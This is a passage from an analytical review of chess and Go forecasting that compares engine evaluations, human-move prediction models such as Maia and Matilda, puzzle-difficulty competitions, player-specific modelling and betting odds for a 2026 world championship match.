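The researchers also found that blunder rates in the same position sometimes varied with the opponent's previous move. In more than 10% of the common positions, the rates after the two most frequent previous moves differed by at least 5 percentage points. An engine's evaluation would normally be the same for both. But some of these comparisons may have had as few as 50 games on each side. With so few games and a blunder rate of 10%, chance alone would often produce a gap of 5 points, so it is unclear how common the effect is.

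Blunder potential is also a machine measurement, because it comes from a tablebase. The single number that summarises a position leaves it out, but a program can calculate it by evaluating every legal move, so part of what the evaluation lacks is available without asking a person.

### Do players make more mistakes when they stand worse?

The engine's evaluation of a position is also related to how accurately people play it. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) analysed more than 150,000 games with Rybka 3, a leading engine at the time. They measured a move's error as the evaluation of the engine's preferred move minus the evaluation of the move played. The average error grew as the position became more one-sided, and it was significantly higher for players at a disadvantage than for players with an advantage of the same size.

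They had expected an effect only when one side was more than a pawn ahead, but it began near equality. They initially thought that players who are well ahead care less about small differences, while players who are behind take risks that an engine can refute but a person might not. If so, some of the recorded errors were reasonable decisions. A move that loses 50 centipawns against perfect play may still be the best chance of saving a lost game against a person.

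To make errors comparable, Regan and Haworth gave each part of an error the weight 1/(1 + x), where x is the distance from equality in pawns. Adding up these weights, a half-pawn error counts as

- ln 1.5 = 0.41 when it takes a player from 0 to −0.5
- ln(2/1.5) = 0.29 when it takes a player from +1 to +0.5
- ln(2.5/2) = 0.22 when it takes a player from −1 to −1.5.

With this adjustment, the average error was about the same across different evaluations, in events of many kinds and from many periods.

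*A Chess Firewall at Zero?* (Regan, 2016) examined 1.15 million positions from games between evenly rated players, using the engines Stockfish 7 and Komodo 9.3. It counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's evaluation by at least 1.5 pawns. Players who were very slightly ahead blundered less than half as often as players who were very slightly behind. Among players rated 2600 and above, the difference was sixfold. Part of this difference may come from the engines.

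A disadvantage of a few centipawns, which players could hardly notice, is unlikely to make grandmasters six times as careless. Regan suspects the cause is how engines evaluate draws. They often find that both sides have to repeat moves, and then score the position exactly 0.00. If a player who is slightly ahead makes a serious mistake, the game may reach one of these drawn positions, so the engine records only a small loss. Draw scores don't hide mistakes in this way for a player already at 0.00 or below. The difference also matters in practice to Regan, who needs realistic human error rates for his work on cheating allegations.

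*Daniel Kahneman 1934 2024 (2024)*, a later post on the same blog, suggests that errors may also be larger in one-sided positions because the engine's own evaluations vary more there. The size of the human effect is therefore uncertain. Whatever its size, the effect can't explain Park's results, because it depends on one side standing worse, and his positions were all close to level, some favouring White and others Black.

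Human results also depend on whose turn it is. In *Human and computer preferences at chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou found that at almost any evaluation, people scored 2 to 3% less when it was their turn to move, while computers showed almost no such effect. A plausible reason is that the player to move has the next chance to make a mistake, but the evaluation is calculated as if they will play the best move. The effect is about as large as Park's typical skew and could have produced some of his results, but when he added the side to move to his baseline, the replication slope barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68.

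### Measuring the difficulty of a whole line

Blunder potential counts the moves available now, or at most one move later. An engine's evaluation often depends on a longer sequence, the principal variation, in which both sides play the moves the engine considers best. In *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, Barthelemy (2025) tried to measure how hard such a sequence is for a person to find.

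His measure starts with the gap between the evaluations of the best and second-best moves. If the gap is Δ centipawns, he assumes that a player finds the best move with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)).

The constant Δ₀ represents the player's skill. Barthelemy set it at 100 centipawns for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts, so experts notice much smaller differences. The entropy of a line is then

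S = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for each half-move, including the opponent's. Barthelemy used lines of eight half-moves. If every best move is obvious, the entropy is close to 0. If the top two moves are equally good each time, it is 8 bits, which corresponds to a 1 in 256 chance of following the whole line.

Suppose the best move is better by 50 centipawns at each of the eight steps. The formula gives a beginner a 62% chance of finding each one and about a 2% chance of finding all eight, so the entropy is about 5.5 bits. An expert has a 99.3% chance at each step and a 95% chance of finding all eight, so the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

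Barthelemy calculated the entropy for about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship and treated lines above 4 bits as demanding. For experts, demanding lines were most common when the evaluation was close to zero, while for beginners and intermediate players they were common from about −400 to +400 centipawns. Around 64% of positions were within 100 centipawns of level. Barthelemy concluded that engine evaluations often have little practical value for ordinary players, who would not find the sequences the evaluations depend on.

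The calculation supports this only partly, because it uses no observed human mistakes. All the games came from a top-level event, and the calculation represented "beginners" by applying a different value of Δ₀ to the same positions. The results therefore describe what would happen if the formula were right.

The formula also treats two equally good moves as a difficult choice. In a position where every move draws, a player can't blunder, so the blunder potential is zero, but the entropy of a line through such positions is at its maximum because the player has only an even chance of picking the engine's top move. When only one move draws and the rest lose heavily, the entropy is low and the blunder potential is high. In the endgames that Anderson and colleagues studied, people blundered more when a single good move had more losing alternatives. Entropy may be a fair measure of how hard it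 is to reproduce the engine's line, which differs from how hard it is to keep the result.

Park also found a pattern that fits blunder potential better. Compared with other positions from the same openings, those with large skews tended to have one move that stood out from the engine's other candidates, and their evaluations changed more as the search went deeper. These differences were modest, and the same measures did not predict the size of the skew among the remaining positions. Barthelemy's measure cannot predict which side a position favours, because it combines the difficulty of both sides' moves into one number.

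### Is there a similar test for Go?

No one appears to have published a test like Park's for Go, one that uses positions with the same win rate, adjusts for the players' ratings, and confirms the result with a second group of players. In the Go forum thread *Has anyone done human/bot winrate correlation 'experiments'?* (2020), someone asked the simpler question of how often a side wins a human game when the engine gives it a 70 to 75% chance, and whether this depends on the players' rank. Nobody in the discussion had any data.

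The closest available comparison covers only the starting position. *PGD* (Gao, 2022) assembled 98,043 professional games from 1950 to 2021 and compared KataGo's win rate for Black with Black's actual results under different komi values.

| Komi | Games | KataGo's win rate for Black | Black's actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1,123 | 64% | 55.5% |
| 5.5 | 21,980 | 56% | 53.2% |
| 6.5 | 46,952 | 48% | 50.4% |
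| 7.5 | 26,819 | 39% | 46.9% |

The professionals' results were in the same order as KataGo's estimates but stayed much closer to 50%. With 7.5 points of komi, the difference was about 8 percentage points, far too large to be due to chance in nearly 27,000 games.

This is the same kind of gap as the one between the Lichess and Stockfish curves for chess. A new curve fitted to human games could remove most of it. Park's result is different because his positions all have nearly the same evaluation, so no curve based on the evaluation alone could produce the differences between them. Gao's table does not adjust for ratings, and it may mix the effect of komi with changes in professional play over the decades.

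A good test for Go would also need to account for the stage of the game. One forum member expected an 85% win rate to be safer for a person at move 200 than at move 50 because fewer moves remain. Another replied that 85% late in the game might mean a lead of only half a point, but something quite different at move 50. A careless endgame move can easily lose half a point. Recording the score lead would help separate these cases, and large collections of amateur games would supply the results. The same study could test Regan's explanation for the jump in chess blunders around 0.00. He predicts that the jump will not appear in games like Go, where repetition is forbidden or draws are very rare.

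### Can people tell where others will go wrong?

At least in chess, human results contain information that the engine's evaluation lacks. Neither Park's skews nor the blunder rates show whether experts can state that information before the game is over.

Anderson and colleagues tested people with an online quiz advertised on two chess forums. Each question showed two endgame positions from real games, with the players' ratings and remaining times, and asked in which one White had blundered. The 720 participants gave about 6,000 answers and were right 69% of the time. The statistical model was right 79% of the time on the same kind of question, although it relied almost entirely on blunder potential and had little other information about the board.

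The participants had some sense of difficulty, but the model may already have captured much of it. Blunder potential was also the best predictor of which answer they chose. The researchers did not report whether combining people's answers with the model improved its predictions, which would test whether those answers add information. Forum users are also not necessarily strong players.

Park's published list of positions and skews would allow a more direct test. A researcher could show grandmasters the positions without names, ratings or results, and ask which side people do better with. If the test used one position from each of the 46 separate lines with large skews, someone guessing would get about 23 right. A grandmaster would need around 31 to show convincingly that they were doing better than guessing. Even then, the researcher would have to check that the grandmaster was judging the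 position and not remembering opening statistics.

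## Do experts add anything once a model of human play is included?

Programs trained on human games have improved a lot since 2020, and they might identify level positions that people misplay at a lower cost than an expert. None of the studies below tested living experts against a forecast that already combines an engine with such a program, so whether experts still add anything is unknown. The studies do show how much a program can already supply of what an expert might say.

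### Training a program to predict human moves

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia. Maia uses the neural network design of AlphaZero, a program that learned to pick the strongest chess move by playing against itself. Maia was instead trained on games between people on Lichess to predict the move the person actually played. For any position, it gives each legal move a probability and estimates the chance that the player to move will win.

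The researchers trained nine versions of Maia, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. They tested every version on about 500,000 positions per band from later games. They left out the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played.

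The best version of Maia matched 52.9% of human moves, compared with 46% for the best version of Leela and 33 to 41% for Stockfish. Each version of Maia was best at predicting players at or slightly above the level it had trained on. Weakening Stockfish did not make it play more like a human. At almost every level, the versions that searched deepest predicted human moves best, even though they were far stronger than the players.

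No model can predict human moves with close to 100% accuracy. If half the players in a position castle and the other half push a pawn, even a perfect model predicts the move played only half the time. Some later studies therefore also use log loss, which is based on the probability the model gave to the move played.

Maia-2 (2024) replaced the nine versions with a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input. Allie (2025) treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words, and also predicts how long a player will think. Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced, uses a network that processes the 64 squares of the board as separate units. Its inputs are the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. They compared the models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games:

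| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia, version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

The earlier positions improve Maia-3's predictions substantially, although going back more than seven positions does not help further. They probably help because people follow plans, so their last few moves can be used to predict the next one. An engine's evaluation includes almost none of this information. Planning may also explain why the blunder rates that Anderson and colleagues measured sometimes varied with the opponent's previous move.

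### From likely moves to practical difficulty

A human-move model can turn an engine's analysis into a forecast for people. The engine gives the value of the position after each move, and the model gives the probability that the player chooses it:

expected score = sum over all moves of (probability of the move × expected score after it).

In the earlier example of a level position with only one drawing move, the model might predict that a player rated 1500 would find that move 50% of the time and one rated 2000 would find it 80% of the time. Their expected scores would then be 0.25 and 0.40.

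This works only if the model's probabilities for mistakes are accurate. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Maia's move predictions to forecast blunders, but networks they trained specifically for that task did far better. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points, and used game results from Lichess to convert Stockfish's evaluations into winning chances. Half the test positions were followed by a blunder, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

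| Program | Board only | Board, ratings, clocks and engine evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a standard statistical method) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Simple neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Network similar to Maia's | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The last column is close to the baseline that an expert would have to beat, because it already includes the engine's evaluation, the players' ratings and the time they have left. These inputs add only 4 points to the best network's score from the board alone. The 75% that Anderson and colleagues reached isn't comparable with these results, because they studied endgames with few pieces and used tablebases to define blunders.

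McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained networks to predict whether more than 10% of the people who reached a position had blundered in it. The best network was right 76.9% of the time. This is probably easier than predicting one player's decision, because grouping many decisions averages out some of the randomness. It is also closer to what experts mean when they call a position difficult. But the test covered only positions that had come up more than ten times, and almost all of these are from the beginning or end of a game.

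Simpler measures of difficulty can fail even when they look plausible. *A Chess Metric*, a blog post on Lichess, proposes an "ease" score that combines how natural Leela's network rates each move before any search with how good the move turns out to be. A score near 1 means the position is easy. In the post's examples, a hard puzzle scored 0.53 and an intermediate one 0.48, so the hard puzzle was wrongly rated as easier. This may be because its first move was easy. The post does not test the score against human results.

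### What happens when a program combines both?

The formula above uses the engine to judge moves and the human-move model to predict them. Engine analysis might also improve the predictions, since strong players avoid many of the mistakes that an engine can detect. Earlier attempts to improve predictions with search mostly failed. Searching ahead lowered Maia's prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points and raised Allie's by only 0.2 points.

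Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, instead treated the engine's results as additional evidence about what a person will play. His program, Matilda, works in four steps:

1. Maia-3 gives every legal move a probability, and Matilda selects the 16 most probable moves. Even for players rated above 3000, these include the move played in 99.7% of positions.
2. Stockfish searches the 16 moves to a depth of 14 half-moves and evaluates each one.
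3. A small neural network compares the moves. It uses Maia-3's probabilities, Stockfish's evaluations, and how much worse each move is than the best one, and it calculates an adjustment for each move.
4. Matilda multiplies each of the 16 probabilities by e^adjustment and rescales the probabilities of all legal moves so that they add up to 100%.

For example, suppose Maia-3 gives a natural-looking capture 60%, a retreat 30% and all other moves 10%, but Stockfish finds that the capture loses a piece. With an adjustment of −1 for the capture and +0.5 for the retreat, the probabilities become 27%, 61% and 12%. Carlson trained the small network on human games, so the size of the adjustment depends on how often people avoid such mistakes. Before training, all adjustments are zero, so Matilda's predictions match Maia-3's.

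In blitz games by players rated above 3000 on Lichess, Matilda raised move-matching accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% and reduced log loss by 18.5%. Below 2800, the reductions in log loss were under 1%. The table shows the reductions by rating. For the last column, Carlson trained two smaller versions of Matilda that differed only in whether they received Stockfish's evaluations.

| Player's rating | Matilda compared with Maia-3, blitz | Effect of Stockfish's evaluations alone |
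|---|---|---|
| 2700–2800 | 0.4% | not tested |
| 2800–2900 | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.6% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 18.5% | 9.6% |

The blitz positions below 2800 came without any Stockfish evaluations, so the small gains there do not show that engine analysis helps to predict only the very best players. Carlson did include evaluations for rapid games from 2500 upwards, and in those games Matilda's gain at 2700–2800 was 6.8%. Part of that gain may come from Matilda's training on rapid games as well as blitz, since Maia-3 trained only on blitz.

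The evidence is much better from 2800 upwards. The version without Stockfish's evaluations improved on Maia-3 by only about half a per cent, so most of the gain did not come from the extra training games and the new network. When Carlson replaced Stockfish with Leela, the effects were nearly the same up to 3000 and somewhat smaller above that.

### Do strong players calculate like an engine?

Carlson thinks the engine helps because strong players calculate. Maia-3 predicts the move that looks natural, and the engine shows when that move has a tactical flaw that a strong player would notice. When the move Maia-3 rated most likely was at least a pawn worse than the engine's best move, players rated above 2800 avoided it 69% of the time, and those above 3000 avoided it 83%.

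The details fit this explanation. Where Maia-3's top prediction had such a flaw and the player chose the engine's top move, Stockfish's evaluations reduced log loss by 41%. Players chose a different move in roughly half of all positions, and there the evaluations made predictions about 4% worse. A forecaster who learns that an engine rates one move far above the others should therefore expect a top player to find it more often, though this makes the forecast somewhat worse when the player doesn't.

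Another possible explanation is that Maia-3 is weak at this level. Its training games from players above 2600 are all in one group, which has no more data than any ordinary 100-point band. Maia-3 therefore had little chance to learn how a 3000-rated player differs from a 2700-rated one, and Stockfish may partly be compensating for that.

Cheating could also produce such a result. Between 76% and 98% of the raw data above 3000 came from engine accounts or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed these, but any cheaters Lichess missed would make an engine look better at predicting "human" moves. Undetected cheaters are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Matilda's predictions improved for 91% of the 105 remaining players above 3000.

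Carlson's experiments with Go help separate these explanations. He replaced Maia-3 with KataGo's human-imitation network, which takes an amateur's rank or the year of a professional's game as input. On its own, this network correctly predicted 52 to 56% of moves. He then compared two versions of the combined program, with and without the results of a KataGo search.

| Players | Reduction in log loss from KataGo's search |
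|---|---|
| Amateurs, 5–6 dan | −0.1% |
| Amateurs, 7 dan and above | 0.0% |
| Professionals, 2014–15 | 1.8% |
| Professionals, 2025 | 2.2% |

Search helped to predict professionals' moves in 2014–15 about as much as in 2025. The earlier players had no superhuman engine to copy or learn from, because AlphaGo did not beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, until 2016. KataGo's network had also trained on professional games, so it should have represented their play better than Maia-3 represents the chess elite. This evidence supports Carlson's view that calculation is part of the reason, although the effect is much smaller than in chess.

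The comparison between amateurs and professionals is less reliable because Carlson used different searches for the two groups. KataGo searched each candidate move separately for professionals but ran one short search for amateurs, which left almost two thirds of the candidates without an evaluation. The test could also have missed a small effect that occurs only in rare, sharp positions.

The right baseline for testing experts depends on the players. In games between club players, a human-move model alone may predict moves about as well as one combined with an engine, as in Matilda, although no one has shown this directly. In games between grandmasters, the baseline should combine the two. Otherwise, an expert who says "she'll see that the capture loses a piece" might beat Maia-3 while providing only what Stockfish could have added. Carlson tested predictions of single moves, so it is still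 unclear how much the combination improves forecasts of results.

### Can programs predict which puzzles people find hard?

Chess puzzles measure difficulty more cleanly than whole games. In a puzzle, the player sees a position and tries to find a winning sequence of moves. Lichess treats each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle, and updates both ratings afterwards. If 1800-rated players solve a puzzle half the time, its rating settles near 1800. The rating therefore measures practical difficulty from many people's attempts, and researchers can check predictions against it.

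In two competitions, held in 2024 and 2025, teams predicted the ratings of chess puzzles from the starting position and the solution. The second, hosted by the FedCSIS conference series, had 42 teams and 1,185 entries (FedCSIS, 2025). *The bread emoji Team's Submission* (Woodruff, Imbing and Cognetta, 2025) describes the system that came second in 2025, with an average squared error about 4% larger than the winner's. That system was an improved version of the 2024 winner.

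The system plays through a puzzle's solution and passes each position to several Maia networks and a Leela network. The last layers of these networks, which would normally choose a move, are removed, so each network outputs its internal description of the position instead. Another network processes these descriptions in order. The system then combines the result with the puzzle's length and 22 estimates from Maia-2 of how likely players of different strengths are to solve it, and predicts the puzzle's rating.

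Networks trained on human games seem to provide most of the useful information about difficulty, and the engine adds a little more. In the 2024 system, a single Maia network had a mean squared error of about 57,000 on Lichess puzzles, compared with about 66,000 for a Leela network. The best pair, one Maia and one Leela network, reached 50,800, but another pair did no better than Leela alone. In 2025, adding Leela to three Maia networks reduced the error only from 39,200 to 38,300.

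The organisers first provided the Maia-2 estimates in 2025, and errors then fell substantially. Woodruff and colleagues changed other parts of their system at the same time and did not test it without the estimates, so it isn't clear how much the estimates helped. Other teams also combined the two kinds of information. Björkqvist, who came third in 2024 according to Lichess, used a modified version of Maia-2 with engine results and hand-designed features in *Estimating the Difficulty of Chess Puzzles*. The system in *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (2024) trained on over 4 million puzzles but came 11th that year, so a large dataset was not enough to win.

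The final rankings are a slightly imperfect measure of skill at predicting difficulty. The competition's puzzle ratings came from fewer attempts than those on Lichess, and its server matched players and puzzles at random. Woodruff and colleagues therefore had to guess how these ratings were distributed and rescale their predictions to fit. A team with the best estimates of puzzle difficulty could still lose places if it guessed the distribution wrong.

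The errors on ordinary Lichess puzzles are more informative. Woodruff and colleagues reduced the mean squared error to 36,100 by averaging all the models they trained in 2025, which gives a root-mean-square error of 190 rating points. If a puzzle's true rating were 190 points lower than predicted, then by the Elo formula a player expected to solve it half the time would actually solve it about 75% of the time. Some of the error is noise in the ratings, but an expert may still be able to help.

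### How good are experts at judging difficulty?

Experts' estimates can be compared with people's actual success in the same way. *Predicting Problem Difficulty in Chess* describes an experiment in which players solved tactical problems and estimated their difficulty. The researchers also trained a program to estimate difficulty using a "meaningful search tree", which approximates how experts search for a solution. A full engine search would be a poor substitute because it includes huge numbers of moves that no person would seriously consider.

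A master who estimates a puzzle's difficulty adds information only by noticing something the program's estimate leaves out, for example that a puzzle rated at 1800 by the program closely resembles a famous combination many players know. Agreement between the master's estimates and measured difficulty would not be enough, because a program may make the same estimates.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking masters to estimate the ratings of puzzles that the program had not trained on, and checking whether their estimates help to predict the program's errors. If r is the correlation between those errors and the part of a master's estimates that the program's predictions do not explain, the best use of the estimates would reduce the program's mean squared error by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 4%, from 36,100 to about 34,700. That reduction is about as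 large as the gap between the top two teams in 2025.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, the study would need about 190 puzzles, which would take roughly 3 hours at a minute per puzzle. A correlation of 0.1 would require about 780 puzzles, or roughly 13 hours. Forecasting game results takes far more data because each game produces only a win, a draw or a loss, whereas a puzzle's rating already combines many attempts.

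### What can a program learn about a particular player?

Experts often talk about the players as well as the position. A commentator might say that a player dislikes passive defence or always exchanges queens when ahead. Programs can learn some of these habits from a player's past games. Carlson reports that retraining Maia on one person's games can improve its accuracy in predicting that person's moves by 4 to 5 percentage points, but this takes at least 5,000 games and does not work with about 1,000.

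Newer methods need much less data because they start from what they have learned about other players. Maia4All first trains on around 2,500 games from each of a set of prototype players. It then matches a new player to similar prototypes and makes further adjustments. It needs as few as 20 games from the new player, according to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026).

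They also adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous twentieth-century players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. On games set aside for testing, average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. The largest improvement was for Alexander Alekhine, from 45.8% to 47.2%, and for a few players the adapted model was slightly worse. Maia-2 has a single category for everyone rated above 2000, so it may have been a poor starting point for world champions.

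In Matilda, Carlson represents each player's habits with 32 numbers. Adding them reduced log loss by a further 0.4% among players rated above 2500. In a separate test on club players, the reduction was 1.1% on average and larger for weaker players. For a player new to the program, the numbers began to help after about 60 moves, or two games.

The improvement was largest in the opening, so the numbers probably largely represent a player's choice of openings. The improvement disappeared when players had less than 10 seconds left. The same method had no measurable benefit in Go, although there were only three training games per professional.

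| Method | Data needed from the player | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining Maia | at least 5,000 games | 4–5 points of accuracy |
| Maia-2 adapted to famous players | most of each player's recorded games | 0.5 points of accuracy |
| Matilda's 32 numbers, player above 2500 | hundreds of moves or more | 0.4% lower log loss |
| Matilda's 32 numbers, new player | about 60 moves | breaks even |
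| The same, with more data | 500 moves | 0.9% lower log loss |

These figures are averages over all positions, and most positions reveal little about a particular player. A weakness that matters in one game out of ten could be useful to an opponent but barely affect the average. The modest figures therefore don't rule out that an expert knows something important about a player, but they suggest that rating and position account for most of what is predictable about people's moves.

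### What might only the expert know?

Even a good model of an individual describes how that person usually plays, while an expert may know that the person is likely to play differently today. Some of what the expert knows is available as data, so a fair comparison would give that data to the program first.

| What the expert considers | What a program could use instead |
|---|---|
| Current form | results since the last rating update |
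| Opening preparation | both players' earlier games, but not new ideas prepared at home |
| Tournament situation | standings, remaining rounds and prizes |
| Time pressure | clock times |
| Hesitation | time spent on recent moves |
| Health and nerves | usually nothing direct |

Programs have already begun to use some of this information. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) built a model that predicts human moves and accepts a written description of the players and the game. A second version also uses the remaining clock time and the time spent on the previous move. In several tests it gave a higher probability to the moves people actually played, although its top prediction was correct slightly less often. A program can therefore use part of what a commentator infers from a long think.

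This leaves health, nerves and secret preparation as the most plausible sources of information that only a person would have. None of these studies measured how much such knowledge improves a forecast, and a rough calculation shows why the improvement might be hard to detect. If illness made a player perform 100 rating points below normal, their expected score near equality would fall by about 10 percentage points on Park's curve. In an otherwise even game without draws, a forecaster who knew about the illness and gave the opponent a 60% chance of winning would have an expected log loss of 0.673, compared with 0.693 for one who forecast 50%.

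That improvement of 0.020 is about six times as large as the one in the earlier worked example. But if an expert has such information in only one game out of 20, the average improvement across all games is 0.001. A study should therefore ask experts, before play begins, to mark the games in which they think they know something unusual, and it should analyse those games separately.

### What would a direct test need?

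A study of complete games could extend the comparison of nested forecasts with one more term:

log-odds that White wins = a + b × evaluation + c × rating gap + m × human-move forecast + d × expert judgement.

To obtain the human-move forecast, a researcher could have the model play out each position 1,000 times at the two players' ratings and count the results. Small errors in the model's predictions could build up over dozens of moves, so the researcher should estimate the weight m from real human games. Using Maia-3's own estimate of the result would be simpler than playing out each position. For games between top players, the forecast should also include engine analysis, for the reasons Matilda's results suggest.

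The study should collect judgements from two groups of experts. One group would see only the position, the ratings and the clocks, all of which the program also has. The other would know the players' names and could watch them play. If the first group's judgements improve the forecast, experts can judge difficulty in ways the program does not capture. If only the second group's do, the useful information is about the players.

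The main obstacle is the number of games needed. If the human-move model already accounts for half of the 8-point gap in the earlier worked example, detecting the remaining 4 points takes about 4,900 decisive games. At a minute per position, that is around 80 hours for each condition, or four hours each for 20 grandmasters. This would be feasible, but it would show only what grandmasters add on average. Finding out which grandmasters are better would take many more games.

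## Do betting odds know more than ratings and engines?

Betting odds are forecasts that people back with money before the result is known. They could supply judgements on thousands of games without anyone recruiting grandmasters. Bettors can also allow for illness, nerves and preparation, which are not normally inputs to models that predict human moves. But bettors can look up the ratings and run Stockfish, so odds are never purely human judgements and may add nothing to what ratings and engines already provide.

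### Turning odds into probabilities

In August 2026, most major bookmakers offered decimal odds of 1.36 on the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan, and 3.00 on the reigning champion, Gukesh Dommaraju of India, according to Chessdom's *Javokhir Sindarov is a clear favorite ahead of historic World Chess Championship* (2026). At odds of 1.36, a winning $1 bet pays back $1.36, including the stake, so betting breaks even if 1/1.36, or 73.5%, of bets win. Chessdom read this as a chance of about 73% for Sindarov. But the same method gives Gukesh 33.3%, and the two chances add up to 106.9%. The extra 6.9 points are the bookmaker's margin.

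The usual way to remove the margin is to divide each figure by the total, which is called normalising:

Sindarov's chance = (1/1.36) / (1/1.36 + 1/3.00) = 0.735 / 1.069 = 69%.

The method also works for a single game with three possible results. Before the first game of the 2018 title match, ChessBase reported odds of 5.5 on Fabiano Caruana (White), 1.35 on a draw and 6.5 on Magnus Carlsen. The inverses sum to 107.6%, and dividing each by that total gives chances of 17%, 69% and 14%. Counting a draw as half a point, the odds gave Caruana an expected score of 0.51.

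Normalising is correct only if every bet on the event has the same expected return. Hegarty and Whelan (2024), in *Comparing Two Methods for Testing the Efficiency of Sports Betting Markets*, tested this with 84,230 football matches and 55,988 tennis matches. They fitted the line

result − normalised probability = α + γ × normalised probability,

where the result is 1 for a winning bet and 0 for a losing one. Both α and γ should be zero if normalising works. In tennis, α was −0.033 and γ was 0.066, so players with a normalised chance of 80% won about 82% of the time, and those with 20% won about 18%. This pattern, in which bets on outsiders lose more on average, is called favourite-longshot bias. Football had a similar one.

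If the tennis line also held for chess matches, Sindarov's 69% would become 70%. The correction is small here but matters more for strong favourites. It may also differ for chess, since *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026) found no such bias in American basketball and baseball odds.

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests a chance of about 70%. Chessdom described these markets as slightly more cautious than the bookmakers, but it compared them with odds that still included the bookmakers' margin. After normalisation, Sindarov's chance was 71% on Kalshi and 66% on Polymarket. The lowest figure among the five sources Chessdom listed was 63%.

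### What did the ratings predict?

Sindarov was rated 2777 in August and Gukesh 2703. With a lead of 74 points, the Elo formula gives Sindarov an expected score of 0.605 per game. If 55% of games are drawn, then in each game

chance that Sindarov wins = 0.605 − 0.55/2 = 0.33

chance that Gukesh wins = 1 − 0.33 − 0.55 = 0.12.

The match has up to 14 games, with faster tiebreak games if the score is 7–7. Over 14 games Sindarov would win 2.9 more games than Gukesh on average, and chance would typically shift that number by about 2.4 in either direction. Adding up all the possible sequences of results gives him an 84.8% chance of finishing ahead, a 7.7% chance of a tie and a 7.5% chance of finishing behind. If both players are equally likely to win the tiebreaks, he has an 89% chance of winning the match.

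The same calculation gives the bookmakers' 69% for a lead of only about 30 rating points. A small advantage in each game builds up over a match, so a modest disagreement about the players' strength produces a large one about their chances of winning the title.

### Why was the market less confident?

The assumed share of draws does not explain the difference. Plysight's *Sindarov v Gukesh, by the numbers* (2026) lists both players' classical games over 14 months against opponents within 50 points of the other finalist's January rating. They drew 52 of these 80 games, or 65%. If the expected score stays the same, more draws reduce the effect of luck. At a 65% draw rate, the ratings would imply about a 92% chance for Sindarov.

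If anything, these results suggest that the ratings understated Sindarov's lead over Gukesh. Against such opponents, the August ratings predict scores of about 53% for Sindarov and 47% for Gukesh. The two players scored 58% and 40%, but about 40 games each are too few to be sure.

Uncertainty about the players' strength explains part of the gap, because ratings reflect past results and the match was more than three months away. If the true difference in strength could easily be 50 points more or less than 74, Sindarov's chance falls from 89% to about 83%. But the uncertainty would have to be around 135 points to lower his chance to 69% by itself.

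Bettors may also have thought that Gukesh would play better in the match than he had in recent tournaments. World Chess' *Gukesh vs Sindarov* (2026) quotes Caruana as saying that Gukesh's ability "doesn't disappear overnight", and notes that Gukesh had already won a title match. Chessdom argued that title matches have mostly been close to 50–50. But Carlsen said in September that there was "no question" Sindarov should be the favourite. In October, the Uzbek grandmaster Nodirbek Abdusattorov put Sindarov's chances at 80%, between the market and the ratings. Abdusattorov is a friend of Sindarov's and was about to help him prepare, so he was well informed but not neutral.

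The price may also have been unreliable. A page on Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, showed Sindarov at 66% when people had traded less than $5,000 on that contract. With so little money involved, traders had little reason to correct a mistake.

### Can the match show who was right?

Sindarov won two of the first ten games and drew the other eight. Gukesh won the eleventh on 7 December (ChessBase, *World Championship Game 11*, 2026), so Sindarov led 6–5 with three games left.

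The ratings predicted 6.7 points for Sindarov from 11 games, and a 30-point rating lead would predict 6.0. He has scored 6, but that is very weak evidence for the market, because chance typically moves an 11-game score by about one point.

The final result will not show which forecast was right either. The ratings give Sindarov an 89% chance of winning and the market gives him 69%, so a Sindarov victory is only 1.3 times as likely if the ratings are right as if the market is. A Gukesh victory would be stronger evidence, since it is 2.7 times as likely if the market is right, but it would still be far from conclusive. Distinguishing the two forecasts reliably would take around 30 matches with similar odds and ratings, or about 60 years at one title match every two years. A useful study therefore has to use individual games, which are much more plentiful.

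### What odds add to ratings in football and tennis

No published study appears to have compared chess odds with ratings over many games, but football gives an idea of what odds can add. Whelan calculated Elo ratings for teams in 11 European countries and used them to predict results, with odds available for 151,254 matches. He measured the predictions by R², the share of variation in results that a regression explains.

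| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Elo ratings | 9.11% |
| Betting odds | 12.13% |
| Both | 12.16% |

Odds therefore explained about a third more than ratings did. In terms of the nested-forecast test, the odds added a lot of information to the ratings, but the ratings added almost none to the odds.

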